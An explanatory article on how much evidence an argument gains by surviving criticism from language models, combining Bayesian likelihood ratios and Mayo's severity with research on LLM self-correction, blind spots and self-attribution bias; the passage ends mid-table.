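# Whether surviving criticism by language models is evidence for an argument

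## How language models are used to test arguments

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. People use chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to criticize arguments. Someone pastes in an argument and asks what is wrong with it. If nothing in the response seems to damage the argument, the person may become more confident in it. How much more confident they should be depends on which flaws the exchange could have revealed, which varies with the model, the wording of the request and whoever judges the objections.

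The practice is common enough for journal editors to write rules about it. In guidelines reprinted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, tells authors to cite any AI tool they use to generate objections to their view or replies to those objections. He adds that such an objection probably came from an earlier author whose work the model was trained on, and that ideally the paper's author would track down that source. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Richard Chappell suggested that referees could test their own objections on a chatbot to catch any that are uncharitable or easy to answer. Models have also written whole referee reports, usually without permission. One graduate student, quoted in Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, complained that anyone who wants a model's feedback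 can ask for it themselves without waiting months for a journal.

Nobody has a good count of how many philosophers test their arguments this way. Maximillian Noichl, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and its threshold. Such software detects generated prose, so it would mostly miss authors who used a model only as a critic and wrote every sentence themselves.

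Skorburg (2026) reports in *Skill Issue* that the American Economic Association decided in August 2026 to add AI-assisted technical checks at the stage where a journal sends a paper back for revision. The mathematician Daniel Litt ran twenty of his own peer-reviewed papers through Refine, an AI reviewing tool, and 272 of its 278 comments identified genuine issues. These figures don't show how many problems Refine missed, which an author needs to know before relying on a report that finds no problems.

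### What a language model does

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights, and training a model means adjusting them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the model's weights whenever its output is wrong. These examples can include books and papers containing philosophical arguments and objections. In post-training, developers reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards are sometimes based on human preferences, but for mathematics and programming they can be based on a check of whether the answer is right. No such check exists for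 an essay on free will, so any skill a model has at criticising one presumably comes from the text it learned from, the preferences of human raters, or training on other subjects that carries over.

Two runs of the same prompt can produce different objections. The program chooses each token by a random draw weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, and each choice affects later predictions, so a different word early on can lead to a different objection. Users can often turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program always choose the most probable token. Outputs vary even then. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to how busy the server is, which affects how many users' requests it processes together. The size of this batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round,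 the order can change the result. For example, a computer calculates 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ as 0 but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 as 0.1. Such a small difference can change which token the program chooses when two are almost equally probable.

A model that misses a flaw in one run may find it in another run with the same prompt. A single report is one sample from the reports the model could have produced.

### The parts of the test

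Stripped down, the test runs as follows.

1. An *author*, who may be a person or a model, states an argument.
2. A *critic*, a model asked to find flaws, produces objections.
3. A *judge*, again a person or a model, decides whether any of the objections succeeds.
4. The author may revise the argument, and the new version may go back to the critic.
5. Someone draws a conclusion about the argument from the result.

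One party can fill several of these roles. In an ordinary chat, the user is both author and judge, so the person with the most to lose from an objection decides whether it succeeds. When a user asks a chatbot to write an essay, criticize it and then revise it, one model fills nearly all the roles.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) pairs arguments with critiques that human experts have scored. One example from the paper shows how much the result of such a test depends on the critic and the judge. The argument claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers hold to be impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion, that Bertie morally ought to marry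 Madeline, does follow, and both premises look like plain statements of fact.

One critique is that the premise about Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because a report of what somebody believes is descriptive, whatever the belief is about. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is aimed at the premise that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion follows only if that premise implies that if Dahlia thinks we ought to do something, we ought to do it. This is a moral claim, although the premise is worded as a description. The same raters scored that critique between 0.95 and 1.

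Suppose a critic raises only the bad objection. A careful judge will dismiss it and accept the argument, since no one has pointed out the real flaw. If the judge is careless and upholds the objection, the argument is rightly rejected, but for the wrong reason. An author who then rewrites the premise about Dahlia's belief will be changing a sound premise and leaving the real flaw in place.

### Three outcomes that people call survival

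An argument survives when the judge upholds none of the objections raised against it. People use "survive" for at least three different outcomes, and each can be subject to a different kind of error.

If the critic reports no flaw, the judge has no objection to assess, so the test depends on whether the critic would have noticed a flaw and reported it. The wording of the request also matters, because "Is anything wrong with this argument?" lets the critic report no flaw, while "Give the five strongest objections" all but rules that out, regardless of the argument's quality.

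In another outcome, the critic raises objections and the judge finds them weak. This can happen with a flawed argument if the critic attacks the wrong premise, as in the Dahlia case, or if the critic attacks the right one and the judge wrongly dismisses the objection. An advantage of this outcome is that it leaves a record, so readers can check whether the failed objections were the ones a specialist would have tried and whether the replies hold up. If the objections were feeble and easily answered, surviving them is little evidence for the argument.

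Finally, the argument may pass only after revision, so the text that passes differs from the one first tested. An example from Cooper and colleagues, which they use for another purpose, illustrates the problem. Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most total good. Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. His objection is almost irrelevant if Alice is explicitly defending the theory for finite cases only. It is legitimate for Alice to restrict her claim in this way, but if she does so after hearing Bob, only the restricted claim has survived, and it would be an overstatement to report that utilitarianism withstood the objection.

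A reader who is told only that an argument "survived criticism by an AI" cannot tell which of these cases occurred. The reader would also need to see the objections, the rulings and the earlier drafts.

### Questions without an answer key

Everything so far applies to proofs and computer programs as well as to essays in ethics, but people have to rely on the test more for what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. These are, roughly, questions for which nobody has realistic access to the correct answer and no widely accepted method exists for finding it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical questions qualify, such as those about the nature of free will or consciousness. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer and whether a fast method exists for factoring large numbers are not conceptual questions, because researchers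 agree on what would settle them. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In the theory of voting, a proof can settle whether a given set of axioms is contradictory, but which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question.

Criticism matters most in subjects where its quality is hardest to check. Where answers can be checked, criticism is one test among several. A faulty program crashes or fails its tests, and a false theorem may have a computable counterexample. These checks come from outside the model and do not depend on the critic's skill. Conceptual questions have few such checks, so an objection is often the only thing that can count against an argument, and there is equally little to check the critic against. If a model wrongly rates an argument about consciousness as sound, later experiments are unlikely to reveal the error.

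Cooper and colleagues think people can judge arguments about questions whose answers nobody knows, because assessing an argument is easier and less contentious than assessing its conclusion, especially when the surrounding debate is in view. They admit that this is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that few of the big philosophical debates have ever been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks accordingly teach the arguments. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because a judge in the test has to decide whether an objection succeeds, and people can agree that an objection is important without agreeing on that.

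The philosopher Dan Kaufman draws a bleaker conclusion from the same failure to settle questions. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues that philosophy will never assemble a "pile of truths", and points out that theories keep returning after their supposed refutation. One commenter replied that this is a selection effect, because questions leave philosophy once they are answered, as the question of whether matter consists of atoms did. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy accumulates a more modest kind of knowledge, of which arguments fail and why. On this view, much of the work is raising one objection after another to a claim until one succeeds, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because it is largely mechanical.

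That expectation is a forecast, so evidence about how well models find flaws has to come from elsewhere. But the description fits the test closely. If philosophical criticism is a search for an objection that works, an argument survives when the search doesn't find one. How much evidence survival provides depends on which objections the search covered. Kaufman's point about returning theories applies to arguments that fail the test. If refutations in philosophy can be overturned, a judge's ruling that an objection defeats an argument is also provisional.

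### Pensatura, a system that runs most of the test itself

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that combines these steps. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes it as a way to get philosophical judgment to people quickly enough to inform their decisions. Pensatura is a working prototype and for now handles philosophical questions about AI research.

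Given a question, Pensatura coordinates separate AI tasks to investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections, then constructs an overall answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. Each argument in the record lists its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. This is useful because an objector can attack either a premise or the step from premises to conclusion, and the record shows which. The system also separates what an author actually argued from later improvements, so a reader should be able to tell a revised argument from the original.

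In the terms used above, models act as both author and critic. They presumably do at least part of the judging too, since an overall answer has to take a position on which objections stand. Pensatura also translates some arguments into Lean, a formal language in which an ordinary program, a proof checker, verifies each logical step. This provides feedback from outside the model, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that when an AI has written the Lean code, readers need to run further tests before they trust the result. Philosophical arguments raise an additional problem, because a checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises as formalised, but not that those premises are true or that the formal version means what the English did. The Aunt Dahlia argument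 would pass because its logic is valid, even though there is a problem with what one of its premises amounts to.

Clay estimates that the project uses around 2 billion tokens a day and expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Those figures measure effort, and would indicate the quality of the criticism only if more effort reliably found flaws that less effort missed. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous and published the piece, calls the project an interesting experiment but doubts its underlying view that the point of philosophy is to produce answers. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success.

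In one of Clay's examples, an AI laboratory is deciding how much power a research system should have, and the system itself had a hand in designing its own evaluations. Clay observes that the value of a pass depends on how the evaluations were constructed. The same is true of an argument that models have written, attacked and cleared: the test should have been one that the argument would probably have failed if it were flawed. If the critic clears every argument, or the judge dismisses every objection, sound and flawed arguments both pass, so survival is no evidence of soundness. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sound argument is to survive than a flawed one, measures how strong the evidence is.

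## What one survived round of criticism is worth

Suppose for now that every argument is either sound or flawed. Two rates then determine the likelihood ratio. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed arguments that the test rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound arguments that it rejects. Both rates describe the critic and the judge together, since an objection counts only if the judge upholds it.

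Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that a surviving argument is sound:

P(sound | survives) = P(survives | sound) × P(sound) / P(survives)

The same rule with "flawed" in place of "sound" gives the probability that a surviving argument is flawed. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(survives) and leaves an equation about odds, meaning the probability that the argument is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed. A sound argument survives with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, and a flawed one with probability 1 − detection rate, so:

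odds after survival = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection rate)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of survival. If the argument fails the test, the odds are instead multiplied by the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate.

Suppose a reader is 30% confident that an argument is sound, and a test rejects 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones. Sound arguments survive the test 80% of the time and flawed ones 40%, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 2. It doubles the reader's odds from about 0.43 to 0.86, which raises the probability that the argument is sound to about 46%. Failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and lowers the probability to about 13%.

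Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such arguments, 30 are sound and 70 are flawed. The test passes 24 of the sound ones and 28 of the flawed ones, so 24 of the 52 survivors are sound. A survivor is still more likely to be flawed than sound, even though the test catches most flawed arguments.

Doctors do this calculation with diagnostic tests. *Clinical classification in low back pain* uses the same numbers, with the probability rising from 0.3 to 0.46, and treats a ratio of 2 as the minimum for a useful finding. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) reports a convention that ratios from 2 to 5 are weak evidence, 5 to 10 moderate and above 10 strong. Raising confidence in an argument from 30% to 90% in one round takes a ratio of 21. A test that wrongly rejects 20% of sound arguments would have to reject about 96% of flawed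 ones to reach that ratio.

### Critics that object too little or too much

The table compares that test with two others, one using a critic that rarely objects and one using a critic that nearly always objects. The reader starts at 30% confidence in each case.

| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of survival | Share of arguments that survive | Confidence after survival | Confidence after failure |
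|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2 | 52% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Rarely objects | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 92% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Nearly always objects | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3 | 8% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Surviving criticism is very weak evidence for an argument when the critic rarely objects. Confidence after survival cannot exceed the starting confidence divided by the share of arguments that survive. If a chatbot passes 92% of the arguments people show it, a pass can raise 30% confidence to 33% at most, whatever the chatbot's two error rates are.

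Surviving the critic that nearly always objects is stronger evidence, but most arguments fail, and failing lowers confidence only from 0.30 to 0.28. The ratio of 3 is also sensitive to small errors in the detection rate, because so few flawed arguments survive. If the detection rate is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the ratio falls to 1.5. The same five-point error in the moderate critic's detection rate would lower its ratio only from 2 to about 1.8.

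A test's value depends on how much more often it rejects flawed arguments than sound ones, not on how many it rejects overall. A test that rejects 85% of arguments regardless of their quality has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a test that rejects none. The number of objections is even less informative, since a user can double it by asking for ten instead of five.

In the pooled results that Baeyens and colleagues cite, the O'Brien test for a kind of tear in the shoulder joint is positive for 66% of people who have the tear and 64% of people who don't. A positive result is therefore only 1.03 times as likely in someone with the tear, and a negative result is about as uninformative. Baeyens and colleagues use such cases against the rule of thumb that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. The corresponding mistake with arguments is to trust one because it survived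 a critic with a high detection rate. Suppose a critic rejects 80% of flawed arguments. If it also rejects 20% of sound ones, a sound argument is 4 times as likely to survive as a flawed one, but if it rejects 60% of sound ones, a sound argument is only twice as likely to survive.

The detection rate also includes rejections for bad reasons, such as when a careless judge upholds the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument. Such a judge will also reject sound arguments, which raises the false-alarm rate.

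Both rates depend on which arguments people submit. Baeyens and colleagues describe *spectrum bias*, in which a trial overstates a test's accuracy because it leaves out mild and borderline cases. Similarly, a critic would look more accurate if tested only on blatant fallacies than if tested on papers by professional philosophers.

### The severity requirement

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks instead how well a test has probed a claim. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) gives two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and if it were false, there must be a high probability that it would not have passed so well. She takes the term "severity" from Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Mayo adds that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough, because the method must have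 been capable of finding them. Telling a model to be ruthless therefore does not by itself make the test severe.

For a single round that an argument either passes or fails, the second condition amounts to a high detection rate. The three critics in the table would then have severities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.95. False alarms matter to the first condition, at least in the version Mayo developed with Aris Spanos. That version requires the result to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which excludes a test that rejects 95% of arguments whether or not they are flawed.

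On both the Bayesian account and Mayo's, surviving the critic that rarely objects is poor evidence. The two accounts differ on the critic that nearly always objects. That critic stops 95% of flawed arguments, so surviving it counts as passing a severe test by Mayo's standard. For a Bayesian, the likelihood ratio is only 3, so a reader who began with 5% confidence in the argument should end at about 14%.

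Philosophers have argued about this gap for decades, and Dethier (2025) reviews the dispute in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*. Colin Howson objected to Mayo with the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is wrong 5% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, even though a positive result is improbable for someone without it. Howson concluded that passing a severe test is no sign that a hypothesis is correct. Dethier argues that this misreads classical statistics, whose founders would have used the known frequency of the disease for a randomly chosen patient.

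Mayo's own example is Isaac, who passes an equally accurate test of college readiness but comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), she denies that the town's rate is Isaac's probability of being ready. Most Bayesians would still count the rate as relevant. Dethier thinks these examples don't settle the dispute, since each persuades mainly people who already accept the approach behind it.

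An argument under test is more like Isaac than the randomly chosen patient, because nobody drew it at random from a population with a known share of sound arguments. The starting figure of 30% is therefore a judgement, and another reader might reasonably start at 10% or 60%. Readers who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is more useful to report.

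Mayo's other complaints are about likelihood ratios themselves. One is that the ratios can leave out how a result was found. She describes a researcher who finds no benefit from a drug, then searches the data until some subgroup of patients seems to have improved. The subgroup's results may fit the hypothesis well, but the researcher would probably have found such a subgroup even if the drug did nothing.

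An author can do the same with a critic by running it five times and reporting only a clean run. If the runs are independent, a flawed argument has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean report from the moderate critic, and a sound argument is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio for at least one clean report is about 1.08, far below the 2 that a reader would assign if they believed the critic had been run only once. A Bayesian who knows about the selection will use the lower figure, so here the two sides can agree.

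Mayo and some Bayesians disagree about cases where the author discloses every run but decided when to stop by looking at the results. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, a reply to Mayo, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) accept that their measure of evidence ignores the stopping rule. They treat severity as a matter of design, and consider before the test whether the experiment is likely to produce strong evidence and unlikely to produce misleading evidence. Mayo answers that the chance of error must also count afterwards, when someone interprets the result.

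Her remaining complaint is that a likelihood ratio may compare a hypothesis with too few rivals. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio, but it barely counts against 30% or 60%. The formula for survival avoids this problem because "flawed" covers every kind of flaw. Its detection rate is therefore an average, which can hide large differences in how often critics detect each kind.

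Suppose half of flawed arguments have a gap in their logic and half have a false premise, and that a round of criticism rejects 95% of those with a gap and 20% of those with a false premise. The average detection rate is 57.5%, close to the moderate critic's, but 16 out of 17 flawed arguments that survive have a false premise. Severity captures this difference well because it applies to one claim at a time. In Mayo's example, water samples average 152 degrees Fahrenheit. The claim that the true mean is above 151 passes with severity 0.84, while the claim that it is above 153 passes with only 0.16. Surviving a round of criticism can likewise be good evidence that an argument has no logical gap but poor evidence that its premises are true.

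### What counts as a flawed argument

The calculations so far have treated arguments as either sound or flawed. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Soundness is a poor measure of quality in philosophy. "Snow is white, therefore snow is white" is sound but useless, while a good argument from evidence may make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Two arguments for opposite conclusions can't both be sound, but both may be worth including in a textbook.

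Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, objects that such a definition leaves open how much justification the premises need. He starts from a proposal by Peter van Inwagen, in which two debaters argue before an audience that is initially neutral. Everyone is intelligent and objective and has unlimited time. On this proposal, an argument succeeds if its proponent could use it to convince the audience. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends this definition against Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, who consider the idea of such an ideal neutral audience incoherent.

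Van Inwagen believes that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion succeeds by his criterion. If "sound" means successful in his sense and a reader is certain that he is right, the probability that an argument is sound starts at zero, and surviving criticism cannot raise it. Hanna proposes a more lenient criterion, on which an argument succeeds if the ideal audience finds that it meets an appropriate standard of evidence. That standard might be "more likely than not" or something stricter, but he doubts it should be as strict as "beyond a reasonable doubt". Arguments can then succeed to different degrees. A critic's detection rate therefore depends on the standard chosen, because an argument that fails one standard may pass another.

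A more workable hypothesis to test is that *no objection exists that informed experts would on reflection find serious*. The formula stays the same, but "flawed" now means that such an objection exists. This version covers arguments that make their conclusions only probable. It also fits what critics do, since one such objection refutes the hypothesis. People can rate objections individually, as Cooper and colleagues' raters did, without first settling whether the conclusion is true.

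The restated hypothesis has a weaker link to truth. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) suggests that nineteenth-century physicists had conclusive arguments for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light but does not exist. Those arguments might have counted as unflawed under the restated hypothesis. Ballantyne also notes that experts can agree on a bad argument because they share a bias. The words "on reflection" are meant to exclude such cases, but researchers can only collect the opinions of actual experts, who may not have reflected enough.

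The hypothesis that an argument has no serious objection also covers objections that nobody has thought of yet. One serious objection would refute it, but since no inspection can rule out every objection, a researcher can say at most that the argument has no *known* serious objection. If a critic then finds a new and genuine one, anyone scoring the critic against the old "unflawed" label will wrongly record a false alarm.

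How much surviving one round of criticism is worth also depends on what counts as a "serious" flaw. Nearly every interesting philosophical argument has a flaw that deserves a reply, but hardly any has a conclusive one, at least according to David Lewis, whom Ballantyne quotes as saying that philosophical theories are "never refuted conclusively", with perhaps a couple of exceptions. Under either definition, the starting probability of a serious flaw is so close to 0 or 1 that one round of criticism would barely change it. A usable definition lies in between, such as an objection that would make the experts much less confident that the argument supports its conclusion.

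Confidence in an argument also differs from confidence in its conclusion, which may be true even if the argument is bad. Suppose a reader gives the conclusion an 80% chance of being true if the argument has no serious objection and 50% if it has one. Surviving the moderate critic raises confidence in the argument from 30% to 46%, but confidence in the conclusion only from 59% to 64%.

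## Whether models find errors in their own reasoning

When a chatbot has drafted an essay, the easiest way to get criticism of its argument is to ask the same chatbot what is wrong with it. How strongly surviving that criticism supports the argument depends on how often a model detects flaws in its own work. Most of the evidence on self-criticism comes from mathematics, code and word puzzles, where researchers can tell whether the model was right.

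Early results were encouraging. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan et al. (2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and revise it using the comments, with no extra training and no information from outside the model. They tested this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, ranging from dialogue to mathematical reasoning. The revised answers did better than the same model's one-step answers in both human ratings and automatic measures, and performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

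A model's second draft can be better than its first even if the model found no error in the first. The request for comments may have contained instructions that the original request lacked, or the model may have received outside information about which answers to change. Later researchers found both problems in the early studies of self-correction.

### Gains that depended on an answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) began by asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, an answer key ended the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide without feedback whether to keep its answer. The table gives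 the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier studies that reported large gains on these questions had used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. The model therefore kept every right answer and got another try at every wrong one, which would raise its score even if it could not find errors. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 four-option questions right and replaces each wrong answer with a random pick from the other three options. About 10 of the 30 wrong answers become right, and the score rises to about 80.

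Without the answer key, the model itself has to determine when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the feedback request with GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

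Self-Refine had a different problem on one task, which was to write text that included a list of required concepts. Refinement raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the original request, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

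In another test, copies of one model debated by criticising each other's answers. The debate used nine responses in total and got 83.0% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. In the terms used here, the answer key was a perfect judge, since using it meant dismissing every objection to a correct answer. The point about the key still matters because nobody has such a judge for a conceptual question.

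### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or can't repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2, split into steps, with the first logical mistake marked. In one solution, the model sorts four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

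The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers gave a model the mistake's location and had it redo the solution from there, results improved on all five kinds of task, and few solutions that had been right became wrong.

GPT-4 was poor at finding these mistakes even though it had not written the solutions, so leniency towards its own work can't explain its failures. When the researchers asked for a verdict on each step separately, the models flagged more of the solutions that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that more checks will produce more alarms if each has some chance of raising one. Checking every premise of an argument separately could likewise raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate.

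Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 mathematics problems each and found that hints about the location of an error made all of them worse at correcting it. The difference from Tyen and colleagues' result may be due to method, since they used the location to restart the solution at the faulty step. Li also found that GPT-3.5, which got 66% of the problems right, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the stronger DeepSeek, which got 94% right, corrected 16.7%. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist correction. If so, the flaws left in a strong model's argument would be the ones its self-critique is least likely to repair. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections.

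Models can also improve a text without being able to recognise the improvement. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had small models revise their responses to make them less toxic, and average toxicity fell. The researchers then showed each model two of its responses from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than their revisions had reduced toxicity. The fact that an essay reads better after self-critique is therefore weak evidence that the critique identified what was wrong with it.

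### Self-Correction Bench

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places.

1. Tsui takes a question and a wrong answer, such as "3" for 1 + 1.
2. In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it.
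3. In the other, Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's own response, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there.
4. Tsui compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each condition.

The *blind-spot rate* is the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses when the error appears to be its own:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

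On very easy questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the mistake and 42.7% of the time when the mistake appeared in its own response, a relative drop of about 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). Over three sets of questions, including harder mathematics, the drop averaged 41.4% for Sonnet 4 and 64.5% for fourteen openly available models. None of these models had been trained to reason at length before answering.

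Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer cut the blind-spot rate of the open models by 89.3%. On school mathematics problems, their accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% they reached when the error was the user's. The models were evidently able to correct most of these errors, but usually didn't without the added word.

Tsui traces this to post-training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In several common datasets, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Training one small model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind-spot rate by 76%.

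Nobody in these experiments asked the models for criticism, so the 64.5% does not measure the share of flaws that self-critique misses. A user who asks "What is wrong with this argument?" has already supplied something like the "Wait".

The errors were also planted, and the model might rarely make such errors itself. Tsui ran a further test on mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes were presented as a user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of the remaining failures may reflect missing knowledge, but the test cannot show how many. Still, changing the apparent author helped these models only a little with errors they had actually left uncorrected.

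### A mathematical account and its assumptions

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) tries to derive the blind spot from the way models generate text. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates that state as it writes. The paper treats an error as a small disturbance to the state. Each update multiplies the disturbance by a matrix, and the product of these matrices describes how the disturbance changes over the whole text.

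The *spectral radius* of that product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying the product repeatedly shrinks every disturbance if ρ is below 1, but some disturbances persist or grow if ρ is at least 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then carries forward and makes its own continuation look probable. They add that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its effect on the state, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

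The theory makes four assumptions:

- A single update can magnify a disturbance only by a limited factor.
- The model forms each new state by adding something to the previous one.
- The largest eigenvalue occurs only once.
- Each step of reward-based training changes the model by a limited amount. Only a separate result about training needs this.

These assumptions are fairly ordinary, but the argument built on them has serious problems. The proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain, because it treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance to its state. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter inserted both errors as text, and they differed only in whether they appeared in the user's turn or the model's.

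The threshold for "Wait" fails when ρ is 1 or more, which is where it is needed. The formula then gives zero or a negative number, so any word should work, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there. They match Tsui's result by setting ρ to 0.95, but at that value their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. They also derive that the word's effect must be below the threshold, but then conclude that it must be above it.

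They do report a correlation between ρ and the blind-spot rate. Text models trained on example answers had ρ between 1.08 and 1.42 and blind-spot rates of 61% to 70%, while models trained with rewards had ρ between 0.74 and 0.91 and rates of 8% to 14%. But the difference in training could affect both numbers. Tsui's explanation is better supported, since changing the training examples changed the blind spot.

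### Asking in the same conversation or a new one

A model can critique its own argument in the conversation that produced it or in a new one, where it sees only the finished text. In the new conversation, the model has the same weights but no record of having written it.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models assess their own work less accurately in the conversation where they produced it. Models wrote fixes for software problems and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct, and the researchers ran tests to see which ones worked. When models rated the fixes in a new conversation, the probability that a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one was 0.99, where chance would be 0.5. It fell to 0.92 when the request for a rating followed in the same conversation and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single reply.

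Ratings rose more for faulty fixes than for working ones. This is harmful for someone testing an argument, because it lets more flawed work through and so lowers the detection rate. Giving reasoning models more room to think did not consistently help.

Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the request attributed the code to the model, attributed it to another model or named no author. Placing the work in the model's own earlier turn did make a difference. Asking a chatbot to pretend that a stranger wrote its essay is therefore unlikely to have the same effect as pasting the essay into a new conversation.

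The advantage of a new conversation is less clear when the critic has to find particular errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |
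| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

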